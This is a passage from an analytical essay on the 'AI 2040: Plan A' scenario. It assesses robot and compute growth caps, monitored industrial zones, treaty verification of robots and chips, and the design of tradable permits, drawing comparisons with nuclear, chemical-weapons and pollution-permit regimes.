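Quadrupling every year allows as many robots in 2036 as doubling every year allows in 2040. By 2040, quadrupling allows 256 times as many robots as doubling, 5.2 trillion compared with 20 billion. With today's population, that would be about 15,000 robots per American compared with about 60.

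These are ceilings, and AI 2040: Plan A does not predict that the United States will have 5 trillion robots. Its growth forecast makes that number unlikely. If robots multiplied fourfold a year while output grew by about 80%, then by 2039 there would be more than 200 times as many robots for each dollar of output as in 2032. Long before that, an extra robot would probably add too little to be worth buying, even if the permit cost almost nothing. A fixed cap of fourfold growth a year would therefore limit companies at first but might stop limiting them later in the 2030s. A cap of one doubling a year would be much closer to the economy's growth rate and could restrain robot numbers for the whole decade.

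### The economy under the cap

Even with these limits, the scenario's economy grows far faster than any economy has before. American output grows by about 50% in 2032, compared with a usual rate of around 3%. Growth rises above 80% in 2033 and stays there until 2039. By then, the economy is about 90 times larger than it was at the start of 2032.

In the economic model for AI 2040: Plan A, world GDP grows 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of 70% a year. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement noticed that the footnote with this figure said "200x orders of magnitude", which would be a vastly larger number. The same footnote also has the average person becoming about 200 times wealthier, so 200-fold must be the intended figure.

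The growth forecast has drawn the sharpest criticism. Hamamoto quotes James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute think tank, who doubts that any realistic scenario could include 50% growth in one year. He notes that even 50% over five years would be extraordinary for a country as rich as the United States.

Binder's input-output model is a better test than past growth because, like Plan A, it assumes that machines do all the work. Once the model includes construction delays and some consumption, growth reaches 80% a year only if factories never stop. Under Plan A, people would also spend a large and growing dividend, leaving less output to reinvest. Growth above 80% therefore seems to require much better technology than Binder assumes. It may be reasonable to expect such technology from AI as capable as the best human experts, but Plan A's forecast then depends, like the case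 for the fourfold limit, on how quickly production costs would fall.

The scenario also estimates that AI and robots do about 20% of all work, measured by economic value, in 2032 and 85% in 2035. If people did the same amount of work in both years, total work would grow a little over fivefold. Three years of 80% growth would make output almost six times larger, so the forecasts for work and growth are roughly consistent. The 50% growth in 2032 is harder to explain. If machines do a fifth of the work, they add only a quarter to what people do, and some of that would have been added in earlier years. Most of the growth would have to come from better methods or more equipment, unless measuring work by its value greatly understates how much cheap AI does.

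Published employment figures differ more widely. In the edition that Hamamoto read, 52% of people have jobs in 2033 and 17% in 2038. 80,000 Hours reports that 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s, and Pethokoukis criticised a fall to 12% by the end of the decade. These figures can't all come from the same measure in the same edition, because employment would have to fall to 8% and then recover. The numbers may have changed between editions, or some may be shares of the whole population and others shares of adults. In every version, though, most people who now work for pay no longer do so by the late 2030s.

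AI 2040: Plan A describes the results of its economic model as uncertain. It expresses more confidence that AI would transform the economy and that governments could build up enormous public funds from it. The dollar amounts also depend on how prices change. In the scenario, automation makes manufactured goods and mental work very cheap, while land and other things in fixed supply become more expensive. People who are on average 200 times wealthier could buy vastly more machines and medical advice, but not 200 times as much city land.

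## How could monitored zones contain robot industry?

To enforce a cap on robots, governments would need an accurate count of them, and Plan A's ceiling for 2032 would allow 80 million in the United States alone. Governments could not easily search every workshop and warehouse in the country for robots that lack permits. Plan A's controlled economic zones would narrow the search. A zone would still be harder to monitor than a data centre, because a data centre holds rows of similar machines in one building, while a zone might hold thousands of different factories and send out goods all day.

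### What a boundary adds to a cap

If robot factories were allowed only inside monitored zones, any factory outside them would break the rules whatever its output, so inspectors would only have to find it. They could limit counting robots and checking permits to a short list of known sites inside the zones. Without zones, they would have to do both at every robot factory they found.

A boundary also lets inspectors check one count against another. Nuclear inspectors do this with uranium and plutonium, and the same sum works for robots:

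expected stock = opening stock + robots made + robots brought in − robots taken out − robots scrapped

Suppose a zone starts the year with 1,000,000 robots, makes 600,000, ships out 200,000 and scraps 50,000. It should end the year with 1,350,000. If inspectors find only 1,340,000, the zone's managers must account for the missing 10,000. If inspectors find more than 1,350,000, the managers have made robots they didn't declare.

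This sum is more reliable for robots than for plutonium, which inspectors have to measure. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. At a plant that handles 8 tonnes a year, a 1% measurement error is 80 kilograms, ten times that amount. Robots come in whole units, so a careful count can avoid this kind of error.

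The parties would also know where the industry was if they ever had to shut it down. Robot factories scattered across a country would be much harder to disable. But a zone full of factories would be an obvious target in a war.

Fewer, larger zones are easier to guard. If n equal square zones have a total area A, their combined perimeter is 4√(nA). Splitting one square zone of 100 square kilometres into a hundred square zones of one square kilometre each would increase the total perimeter from 40 to 400 kilometres and require many more gates.

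Designers must also decide whether robots may leave the zones, which is a harder question. If robots must stay and only finished goods may leave, guards have a simple rule to enforce. If the zones also supply robots to hospitals and homes, guards can only record which robots leave, and someone has to track them afterwards.

### What inspectors could count

A factory's use of power and materials is worth tracking along with the robots it makes, because any robots its operator hides still took power and materials to build.

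| Item | How inspectors could count it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | Serial numbers, on-site counts, scanners at the gates | Owners can fake serial numbers or move robots in pieces |
| Chips | Makers' sales records, visits to data centres | Smugglers buy through shell companies |
| Electricity | Meters at substations, satellite images of power lines and waste heat | The total gives no indication of what the power is for |
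| Steel and copper | Weighbridges and customs declarations at the gates | Ordinary factories use the same metals |
| Finished goods | Customs declarations and spot checks | Officers can open only a small share of shipments |

Chip smuggling shows why paper records and border checks would need support from inspectors who can walk into a factory and count what is there. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, people expecting a chip inspection have faked serial numbers. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, describes smugglers who get AI chips into China by relabelling shipments as tea or toys. Its researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for chips that the United States doesn't allow China to buy.

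Combining the methods would make cheating harder, because a factory manager who under-reported robots would also have to under-report electricity, metal and shipments by matching amounts to different inspectors. But honest mistakes can cause small mismatches too. *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that every monitoring instrument in the plan ultimately relies on human judgement made under great pressure. If 10,000 robots are missing from a zone's count, an official has to decide whether the cause is bad bookkeeping or a secret army. Better instruments could make such cases rarer but not eliminate them.

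### Tracing chips and tracing robots

New AI chips are unusually easy to trace because only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design them, and only a few, such as TSMC, Intel and SMIC, can make them. Auditors at the manufacturing plants could follow each new chip to a licensed data centre. For chips already in use, Plan A proposes looking for giant data centres and tracing the remaining chips through the makers' customer records. Plan A estimates, according to Astral Codex Ten, that this would locate 98.5% of them. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centres that owners could declare, and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new one.

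*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out a timetable for finding AI chips. It aims to halt the most dangerous AI research rather than manage its growth, but monitored zones would require the same search. Governments would start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They would take two years to find the rest, down to a threshold of 16. Starting with the largest clusters makes sense because a few large sites hold most of the chips.

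Smuggling casts some doubt on the 98.5% estimate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's compute, which implies a total of around 2 million. Only 30,000 chips would be 1.5% of that. So for about a third of China's chips, a maker's sales records may lead to a shell company rather than a data centre. Inspectors could still find many of these chips by looking for the buildings and power lines, and China would have agreed to declare them. Chips from 2025 would also be a small part of the total by the time of a deal in 2029. That is only partly reassuring because, as Scher and colleagues argue, the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share.

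Robots have no such bottleneck, because their motors, batteries and sensors are much like those in cars, power tools and phones, and companies in many countries make them. The consultancy Deloitte reports that the cost of manufacturing a humanoid fell by 40% between 2023 and 2024, partly because sensors and actuators (the motors that move the joints) got cheaper and partly because manufacturers had more suppliers to choose from. Each new supplier is also another company for inspectors to audit. Robots could eventually make the parts themselves, and then there might be no sales records to check.

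Inspectors might do better to trace the AI that directs the robots. If the robots depend on a large AI model in a data centre, monitors there could notice an unregistered fleet and cut it off. This would work less well if robots could run capable models on onboard processors, which might be no more powerful than those in consumer electronics. The chip rules' protection against hidden robots therefore depends on how little computing power a capable robot needs, which nobody knows yet.

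### What is "AI-enabled industry"?

Plan A's rule applies to "AI-enabled industry", a term whose obvious definitions are either too broad or too narrow. If it means any business that uses AI, it will soon cover nearly every business. SCSP (2025), another American think tank, expects AI-driven robots in factories, laboratories, warehouses, farms and space exploration.

A definition based on robots would be clearer but would leave gaps. CSET's *Section 232 National Security Investigation of Imports of Robotics and Industrial Machinery*, a submission from a Georgetown University research centre, cites the usual standard, which defines a robot as a programmable mechanism that moves in two or more axes with some autonomy. The robot industry's federation excludes software, drones and self-driving cars from its definition. Factories where AI directs human workers would also be exempt, however much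 they raised output. The definition would also cover the millions of industrial robots already at work, many of them in ordinary car plants that nobody considers dangerous.

Another option is to define the term by what a factory makes. The danger comes from machines that build more machines, so a government could confine the production of robots, chips and factory equipment to the zones and leave bakeries and shoe factories alone. This definition fits the rule's purpose best. However, the feedback loop runs through much of the economy, and in Binder's model it depends far more on construction and machinery than on robot-making. A zone could hold the machinery makers, but construction has to take place wherever people want the buildings.

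Farms, hospitals and homes raise the same problem, because crops need land and patients need care near where they live. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) lists healthcare among the most promising uses for humanoids, so strictly confining robots to the zones would give up some of their most popular benefits. A government could exempt robots that care for people or pick fruit, but a general-purpose robot that can do those jobs could also assemble other robots. It would be safer to exempt only machines built for a single task, or small numbers of robots at each address. Scher and colleagues take the second approach with chips, exempting clusters of 16 H100-equivalents or fewer.

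The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a similar problem, because many of the chemicals used in weapons also go into pesticides, plastics or ink. The treaty sorts chemicals into three groups by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them, and sets different limits for each. For the group that industry uses most, a plant must declare production above 30 tonnes a year and accept inspections above 200 tonnes. A zone treaty could likewise ban all robot factories outside the zones, require other factories to declare their robots if they have more than a set number, and ignore those with fewer. Negotiators would still have to agree on the number, and each country would want one that suited its own industry.

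### What earlier zones and inspections achieved

The United Nations trade body counted almost 5,400 special economic zones in 2019, and many have a customs boundary of the kind Plan A would need. China opened the best-known one, Shenzhen, in 1980 and separated it from the rest of the country with a fence about 85 kilometres long. Travellers from inland needed a pass to enter. The zone was a huge economic success, and the city outgrew its fence, so the government extended the zone to the whole city in 2010 and abolished the old boundary in 2018. Most zones have done less well. A 2017 World Bank review found that they had generally grown no faster than the economies around them.

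These results are weak evidence of how well zones could limit industry, because governments built the zones to attract it. Companies that disliked the terms could stay outside, a choice they would not have under Plan A. Success like Shenzhen's would also create pressure to move the boundary of a Plan A zone. Unlike Plan A, American proposals for "special compute zones" aim to help companies build data centres and power stations sooner, by relaxing permitting rules. Faster permitting might help a government persuade companies to move into a controlled zone, but it provides no monitoring.

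Nuclear safeguards are a closer parallel, and they have worked much better at declared sites than elsewhere. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites and found nothing wrong, while Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme in other buildings. Countries later agreed to give inspectors wider access. Scher and colleagues note that the agency has also relied on intelligence from governments, including satellite images, in the cases of Iran's undeclared enrichment and North Korea's undeclared plutonium. North Korea refused the agency's demand for a special inspection.

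Zones would probably have the same weakness. Inspectors would know much more about the factories inside the boundary than about the rest of the country. They would also lack an equivalent to one of nuclear inspectors' best tools, wiping surfaces with a cloth to pick up traces of uranium enrichment. A room that once held a robot assembly line contains no traces as distinctive as these.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors have made thousands of visits to ordinary chemical companies, which shows that private industry can operate under routine international inspections. By 2023, inspectors had also confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. The treaty has worked less well against undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile, but investigators later concluded that its forces had used nerve gas again in 2017. Any member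 can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another country, but none has ever done so.

Scher and colleagues propose a faster version of the challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and officials could search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. But an inspection would need the consent of every member of a council that would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could block a search of its own territory. A zone treaty would do better to adopt the Convention's rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it.

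### How large could a hidden robot factory be?

How large a factory could be without being noticed depends on its power use, its purchases and how closely anyone looks. Scher and colleagues think satellites and electricity monitoring would be very useful for finding a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents but much less useful for finding one of 1,000. Each H100 draws about 700 watts, so the larger cluster needs around 10 megawatts (MW) including cooling. Suppose, then, that inspectors notice any unexplained site that draws more than 10 MW.

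Suppose also that making one robot takes 100 kilograms of materials, 30 motors, and 5 megawatt-hours of electricity, including the power to make its parts and run the robots that assemble it. These are round numbers for illustration. A factory that runs on P megawatts for all 8,760 hours of the year then makes 8,760 × P/5 robots.

| Robots per year | Average power | Materials | Lorry loads of 20 tonnes | Motors |
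|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17,500 | 10 MW | 1,750 tonnes | fewer than 2 a week | 525,000 |
| 100,000 | 57 MW | 10,000 tonnes | about 10 a week | 3 million |
| 800,000 | 457 MW | 80,000 tonnes | about 11 a day | 24 million |

On these assumptions, a factory could make about 17,500 robots a year before its power use revealed it. Its steel and copper deliveries would not attract attention, since two lorries a week is normal for a small business. However, an inspector with access to suppliers' sales records might notice an unknown company buying half a million motors, unless the factory made its own.

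The result depends heavily on how much electricity it takes to make each robot. At 1 megawatt-hour, which might be enough for a factory that bought most of its parts ready-made, the same 10 MW would produce about 88,000 robots a year. A factory could also be hidden inside a larger one. An aluminium smelter can use hundreds of megawatts, so another 10 MW would barely change its electricity bill. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every smelter to look for hidden data centres, and the inspectors could look for robot factories on the same visit.

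The finished robots might be easier to find than the factory. *We don't even measure national robotic labor capacity*, a forum post, gives a humanoid's average power draw as about 1.1 kilowatts. At that rate, 17,500 of them would use nearly 20 MW, twice as much as the plant that made them. Monitoring electricity use would be more likely to reveal robots at work than robots in storage, which would use almost no power.

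A 10 MW factory's output of 17,500 robots is about 0.02% of the American ceiling for 2032. To exceed that ceiling by 1% in a year, a government would need about 46 such factories, or one that used as much power as a large smelter. A hidden 10 MW data centre is more serious. By Scher and colleagues' figures, its 10,000 H100-equivalents could reach their proposed limit for a training run in little more than a day. A treaty can therefore tolerate more missing robots than missing chips, at least at first.

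The margin would shrink over time, because robots can build more robot factories. If hidden production doubled every year and spread to new sites as it grew, after six years it could exceed a million robots a year across 64 sites, none above 10 MW. Scher and colleagues would allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, too few to search that many sites quickly. They also hope that whistleblowers will expose secret projects, since even a compartmentalized project involves many people, but an automated factory might employ almost nobody who could report it. Inspectors would therefore need to find hidden production in its first few years.

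### Objections to the zones

*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, defends Plan A's chip rules against some critics who have called them an "Orwellian dystopia". It argues that the rules would require chip factories, their large customers and data centres to register and accept inspections, while owners of phones and laptops would not need a licence. The essay compares this with American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, which are a nuisance to doctors and pharmacists but have not led to mass surveillance. Training a leading AI model on phones and laptops would take 5% to 10% of all those in the world, too many for anyone to gather in secret. The essay concedes that governments might have to limit or redesign consumer chips if production grew to about twice today's level.

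The comparison with medicines is convincing for chips but less so for robots. The AI chip industry consists of a few very large companies, while a rule about robots could affect any workshop, farm or clinic. Zones could reduce surveillance by concentrating it where few people live, but only if robots mostly stay inside them. If tens of millions of robots worked in homes, a government that wanted to track each one would have a reason to monitor the homes too. Scher and colleagues argue that the greater threat to freedom is a race that leaves superintelligence under the control of perhaps one to ten people. This argument supports monitoring chips, but it supports robot zones only to the extent that robots would help someone win the race.

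Companies might also fear that foreign inspectors would steal their methods, though existing treaties offer some protection. The IAEA must protect any commercial secrets it learns, and its staff can face criminal penalties for leaks. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a company can cover sensitive equipment and negotiate which rooms inspectors enter. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the inspected country would also have to approve the members of each challenge inspection team. Counting robots at a gate reveals much less than watching them work, so monitoring only the boundary would protect some secrets. But in a zone that could produce weapons, inspectors would probably need to know what the factories were making, and monitoring the boundary would not be enough.

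Zones could make some regions much richer than others. Land near a zone would rise in value, and the local government might collect far more tax. Regions without a zone could lose factories they have now. Since robots would do most of the work, the zones would not concentrate jobs as Shenzhen did, and a national dividend could share the income widely. Governments could also place zones in poorer regions, though the best sites would have ports, cheap power and plenty of empty land.

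One reviewer who largely endorses Plan A was unsure about its geographical restrictions and expected serious disputes over the definition of a robot. The doubt about geography is reasonable, because governments that could reliably track every robot by its permit would have little need for a boundary. Without such tracking, a boundary is valuable, but every robot that leaves for a farm or hospital weakens it. The case for zones is therefore much stronger for factories that make robots, chips and machine tools than for the robots' everyday work, because the factories can operate in one place and serve customers everywhere.

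## How would tradable permits for robots and compute work?

A ceiling of 80 million robots has no effect until each company knows how many it may build or run. A government therefore has to decide what unit a permit covers, set the total, issue the permits and let companies trade them. It must then check that each company has enough permits for its robots, and punish any company that is short. The choice of unit matters most, because companies will build more of whatever the unit undercounts.

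### What one robot permit should cover

Plan A's rule of one permit per robot, at about $200,000 per permit, would encourage companies to buy larger robots. Suppose a standard robot costs $100,000, and a larger one with four arms costs $220,000 and does twice the work. Without permits, a company would save $20,000 by buying two standard robots instead of the larger one. With permits, the two standard robots would cost $600,000 and the larger one $420,000. If every company chose the larger model, the country could stay under its ceiling with twice as much robot labour as the government intended.

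A simple count of robots would also price out small machines, because few people would pay $200,000 for a permit to run a cleaning robot. Robots vary widely, and Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* considers humanoids, four-legged robots, drones and wheeled robots separately.

The obvious remedy is to weight robots by how much work they can do. Officials could time each model on a standard set of tasks, such as lifting, carrying and assembling, and compare it with a reference robot. A model that did twice as much work as the reference robot would need two permits. The larger robot in the example would then cost $620,000, and the company would go back to buying two standard ones. A cleaning robot with a tenth of the reference robot's capacity would need a tenth of a permit, costing $20,000.

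The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, provides a precedent by weighting each tonne of a chemical by the damage it does. A tonne of halon-1301, used in fire extinguishers, counts as much as ten tonnes of the refrigerant CFC-11. Those weights reflect chemistry, which doesn't change, but a robot's capacity can triple overnight if its owner installs better software, so officials would have to keep retesting models already in use. Manufacturers could also cheat on the tests. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them.

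Weights based on hardware, such as motor power and lifting strength, would be much harder to fake but would miss improvements in the AI that directs the robot. If each robot's work capacity doubled every year, a rule that let the number of robots grow fourfold in a year would let total robot work grow eightfold, while a rule that let total work capacity grow fourfold would let the number of robots only double. Hardware weights may be good enough if the main worry is how fast a country could build weapons or chip plants, since motors and metal limit both, but they would be a poor way to slow job losses.

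A government could also attach the permit to a part that is hard to make. According to Epoch AI, the main bottleneck in humanoid production is high-precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement. Current supply is enough for roughly 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the number now produced. Larger robots with more joints would need more permits, and inspectors could focus on a few gear factories. But at $200,000 a robot, engineers would have a strong reason to design joints that work without these gears.

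### What one chip permit should cover

Counting chips in H100-equivalents requires an agreed way to measure their speed. Bornstein and Bedi rate an H100 at about 134 trillion operations a second for 16-bit arithmetic. Nvidia also rates the same chip at about 990 trillion when it uses its specialised matrix circuits, as most AI programs do. Both figures are correct, but they differ sevenfold, so a treaty that didn't specify which one it meant would leave room for very large disputes.

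Chip designers have already adapted their products to official measures of performance. In 2022, American export rules limited a chip's computing speed and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which computed as fast as an H100 but had slower links, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model on about 2,000 of them. After the government tightened the rules, Nvidia designed the H20, which has about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed but more memory and faster access to it. Since memory often limits how fast a chip can run a finished model, an H20 can match or beat an H100 at that job, yet it would count as only about a seventh of an H100 if measured by arithmetic speed.

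A better unit for permits would be the higher of two scores for each chip, one for training models and one for running them. It would still not account for better algorithms, which let the same chip do more each year. A cap on compute therefore limits AI progress less than the cap's growth rate suggests.

### Setting the total and issuing the permits

If the Consortium limits growth to fourfold a year, it must still decide which number to multiply by four. Suppose this year's ceiling is 80 million robots, but companies make only 40 million. If next year's ceiling is four times actual production, it will be 160 million, and companies will have a reason to build robots they don't need, just to keep the ceiling high. If it is four times the old ceiling, it will be 320 million, and production could grow eightfold in one year. A schedule of fixed numbers, agreed in advance, would remove the incentive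 to overbuild but could turn out far too loose or too tight.

The government must also choose between permits to make a robot and permits to run one. A production permit is simpler to enforce because the manufacturer hands it over when the robot leaves the factory, so inspectors need to visit only the factories. But it lasts as long as the robot does, so owners would keep old robots going to avoid buying another permit, and the government could not reduce the number in use without buying some back. Yearly operating permits would let the government reduce the total by issuing fewer, but it would have to count every owner's robots each year, including those on farms and in homes. Such a count is manageable for chips because most are in large data centres, but production permits look more practical for robots, perhaps with yearly permits for large fleets.

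Permits can be free or for sale. Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, describes Plan A as auctioning them. Many carbon markets instead give out a large share for free, because governments fear that companies will otherwise move to countries with laxer rules. Bornstein and Bedi describe two formulas for doing this. Under *grandfathering*, a company receives a fixed fraction of its past emissions. Under *benchmarking*, it receives

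permits = output × benchmark × adjustment,

where the benchmark is the pollution that an efficient company would cause per unit of output.

Neither grandfathering nor benchmarking suits a limit on robots. Grandfathering would reward companies for building as many robots as possible before the rules took effect. Benchmarking gives a growing company more permits, so the total would rise with output unless officials scaled every company's share back down. An auction sells a fixed number of permits and avoids both problems. If nearly every country joined the Consortium, companies would also have few places to move to, which would remove the main reason for free permits. Auctions need a limit on how many permits one buyer may hold, since a rich company could otherwise buy them just to keep its competitors from getting robots.

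### Trading, saving and linking

Trading moves permits to the companies that gain most from them. If a hospital supplier would gain $250,000 from one more robot and a warehouse would lose $150,000 by giving one up, a permit sale at $200,000 leaves each $50,000 better off, and the number of robots stays the same. The regulator doesn't have to decide which industry deserves the robot. But the highest bidder might be an arms manufacturer, so the regulator would still need separate rules on what robots may make.

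Most pollution markets let companies save unused permits for later years, which evens out prices. Under a safety limit, companies could use saved permits to increase production suddenly. This danger would be smaller if the ceiling rose quickly. If the number of permits quadruples each year, one year's supply is only a quarter of the next year's and a sixteenth of the one after. Companies would also have little reason to save a permit unless they expected its price to rise as fast as the value of their other investments. Saving becomes much more dangerous if the Consortium decides to freeze growth, since companies could then use old permits to keep expanding. Permits that expire after a year or two would prevent this. Borrowing against future permits would be worse than saving, because a company might go bankrupt, or the deal might collapse, before the company returned what it borrowed.

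Separate markets for robot and compute permits would keep each limit intact. Linking them may seem efficient, because a company with too many robot permits could exchange some for chips, but any exchange rate would be hard to defend. Dividing the American compute ceiling for 2032 by the robot ceiling gives 62.5 H100-equivalents per robot. At that rate, a company that gave up 1 million robot permits, just over 1% of the total, could add 62.5 million H100-equivalents, almost a hundred times Epoch AI's middle estimate of all the compute smuggled into China through 2025. The extra chips could speed up an intelligence explosion, and having fewer robots would do little to offset that. Even in separate markets, the prices of the two permits would affect each other, because robots need compute to direct them.

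### Checking permits and punishing shortfalls

At the end of each year, a company would hand in permits to match the inspectors' count of its robots. An electronic register would record who owned each permit, and it would need protection. In January 2011, the European Commission suspended trading in carbon permits after hackers stole about €30 million worth from national registers. Europol estimated that tax fraud in the same market had already cost governments around €5 billion.

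A fine deters cheating only if its expected cost exceeds the price of a permit. If inspectors catch one hidden robot in ten and a permit costs $200,000, the fine must exceed $2 million per robot. Many companies could not pay that, so regulators would also need to confiscate robots and ban offenders from auctions. The American market in sulphur dioxide permits worked with much smaller penalties because meters in chimneys recorded emissions continuously. A power company that exceeded its permits paid $2,000 a ton, adjusted for inflation, and also lost one of the next year's permits for each excess ton. Without that deduction, a rich company could treat the fine as the price of an extra permit, and the cap would no longer limit the total.

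Deposits might work better than fines for some offences. Bornstein and Bedi suggest that AI companies could pay a deposit and get it back with interest if their model caused no safety problems over a set period. They compare this with bottle deposits, which led people in Michigan to return 95% of bottles after one year. A deposit on every robot would give its owner a reason to bring it in for scrapping instead of selling it secretly. Inspectors would have to destroy the main parts so that the owner couldn't collect the deposit and then rebuild the machine.

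None of these penalties would work against a government that exceeded its own national limit. One critic of the AI Futures Project's plan objects that it describes how each side could destroy the other's compute but includes almost nothing on how governments, short of doing that, would decide which uses to allow. A permit market could at least provide a milder response to overproduction, such as reducing a country's next issue of permits by two for every robot over the limit.

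### What a permit would be worth

A company will pay for a permit up to the value of what the robot will earn, minus the price of the robot. Money that arrives later is worth less, because the company could have invested in something else in the meantime. If a robot earns E dollars a year after running costs, lasts n years and costs C dollars, and other investments return a fraction i each year, then the permit is worth

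E × (1 − (1 + i)^(−n)) / i − C.

Humanoid robots now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, but *The AI Industrial Explosion* calls a price below $100,000 plausible once factories mass-produce them. If a $100,000 robot earns $200,000 a year for five years, those earnings are worth about $760,000 today at a 10% discount rate. Subtracting the robot's price gives a permit value of about $660,000. At an 80% discount rate, the earnings are worth only $237,000 and the permit about $137,000.

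| Discount rate | Permit for the robot's whole life | Permit for one year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $658,000 | $174,000 |
| 30% | $387,000 | $159,000 |
| 50% | $247,000 | $142,000 |
| 60% | $202,000 | $134,000 |
| 80% | $137,000 | $116,000 |

The last column subtracts the yearly payment that would cover the robot's price over five years. Yearly permits would have much steadier prices, because their value depends less on what investors could earn elsewhere.

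If the discount rate is about the same as the economy's growth rate of 50% to 80% a year, the example gives $137,000 to $247,000, and Plan A's figure of $200,000 is near the middle. Investors in an economy growing that fast would have far better uses for their money than they do today, and would not accept a 10% return from a robot. The reviewer who doubted Plan A's geographical restrictions also thought that $200,000 seemed too low given the plan's other assumptions, and it would be too low at today's discount rates.

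Other assumptions could raise or lower the price substantially. A robot directed by expert-level AI might earn $400,000 a year, which would raise the permit's value to about $500,000 at a 60% discount rate. But the ceiling rises every year, and each robot will probably earn less as their number grows. If earnings halved every year, the permit in the example would be worth about $99,000 at a 50% rate. Cheaper robots would make permits more expensive, because buyers could pay more for the permit if they spent less on the machine. If manufacturers reached Tesla's target of $20,000, each permit would be worth $80,000 more. The example therefore can't show that $200,000 is correct, but the figure is not obviously too low. It does seem too low if a permit lasts only one year and robots earn much more than $200,000.

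All of this assumes that companies want more robots than the cap allows and can get them. A supply of gears for 500,000 humanoids a year is far below a cap of 80 million. If factories were still that limited in 2032, permits would be almost worthless. A permit price close to zero is a sign that the cap isn't restraining anyone.

### Fixing the number or fixing the price

Instead of issuing permits, a government could tax each robot and let companies decide how many to buy. If officials knew exactly how much robots were worth, the two policies would give the same result, since a $200,000 tax and a $200,000 permit add the same cost. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that the results differ when officials are unsure of that value. A cap fixes the number of robots but not the permit price, and a tax does the reverse.

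Suppose that each additional robot lowers the value of the next one by c dollars and raises the harm from the next one by b dollars. Let σ² be the variance of the officials' error about how much robots are worth. The expected advantage of a tax over a cap is then

σ²(c − b) / (2c²).

A tax is better than a cap if c is larger than b. A cap is better if b is larger, meaning that a few too many robots would do much more harm than a few too few.

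For example, suppose each robot costs $100,000, and officials expect companies to buy 80 million of them if each is taxed at $200,000. Companies would then stop buying when one more robot would bring in just $300,000 over its life, in today's money. If robots turn out to be 25% more valuable than expected, one more robot would bring in $375,000 when there are 80 million, so companies will buy more. If doubling the number of robots lowers that value by a fifth, companies will stop at 160 million, twice the intended total. With a cap, the total stays at 80 million, and the price of a permit rises to $275,000.

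Whether a cap or a tax is better for robots depends on the danger. Harm might rise steeply once a country has enough robots to win a war or rebuild its chip plants in a few months, which favours a cap. The harm from displacing workers probably rises more gradually, so a tax might do nearly as well and would spare companies the swings in permit prices. But a single year with the wrong tax could be a serious mistake, because if production quadruples every year, three-quarters of all robots come from the latest year. The argument for a carbon tax that economists often draw from Weitzman's result therefore doesn't carry over to robots, since it relies on a single year's emissions adding little to the carbon already in the air.

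A cap is also easier than a tax to write into a treaty. Inspectors can compare the number of robots with the limit, but a government that promised to tax its robots could secretly return the money to manufacturers as subsidies.

Most proposals for robot taxes have had a different purpose. *The AI Debate We Need* (Mahroum, 2018) traces the idea to Mady Delvaux of the European Parliament and notes that Bill Gates later endorsed it. The economist Robert Shiller thought it deserved a hearing because automation harms people who have no say in it. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed taxes on automated labour in a paper called *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (The Next Web, *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund*, 2026). The paper also proposes shifting taxes from payrolls to capital gains (Small, *Sam Altman Says AI Will Soon Cause Widespread Job Loss*, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's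 chief executive, called it a starting point rather than a prescription.

OpenAI aims to replace revenue that governments will lose when fewer people earn wages. A tax raises the most money when it barely changes behaviour, so a good revenue tax would leave companies building almost as many robots as before. To restrain growth as Plan A does, the tax would have to be far higher, and officials would have to adjust it constantly as robots became cheaper and more useful.

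The American government already mixes the two approaches for chips, although it does so to bring manufacturing home. In January 2026, it put a 25% duty on some advanced AI chips, but exempted chips for American data centres, among others. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* describes a plan to let each company import a fixed quantity duty-free, based on how much it commits to produce in the United States. Even a high duty does little to limit how many chips data centres buy if the exemptions are as broad as January's.

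### What earlier permit markets achieved

The **American sulphur dioxide market** is the usual example of a successful permit market. Congress created it in 1990 to reduce acid rain, and trading under the cap began with the dirtiest power plants in 1995. Power plants had emitted about 17 million tons in 1980, and the law set a final cap of 8.95 million. By 2010, emissions were just over 5 million tons, and almost every company had complied every year. Estimates of how much the market saved compared with ordinary regulation range from about 15% to 90%. Some of the improvement would have happened anyway, because cheaper rail transport let power plants buy low-sulphur coal from Wyoming.

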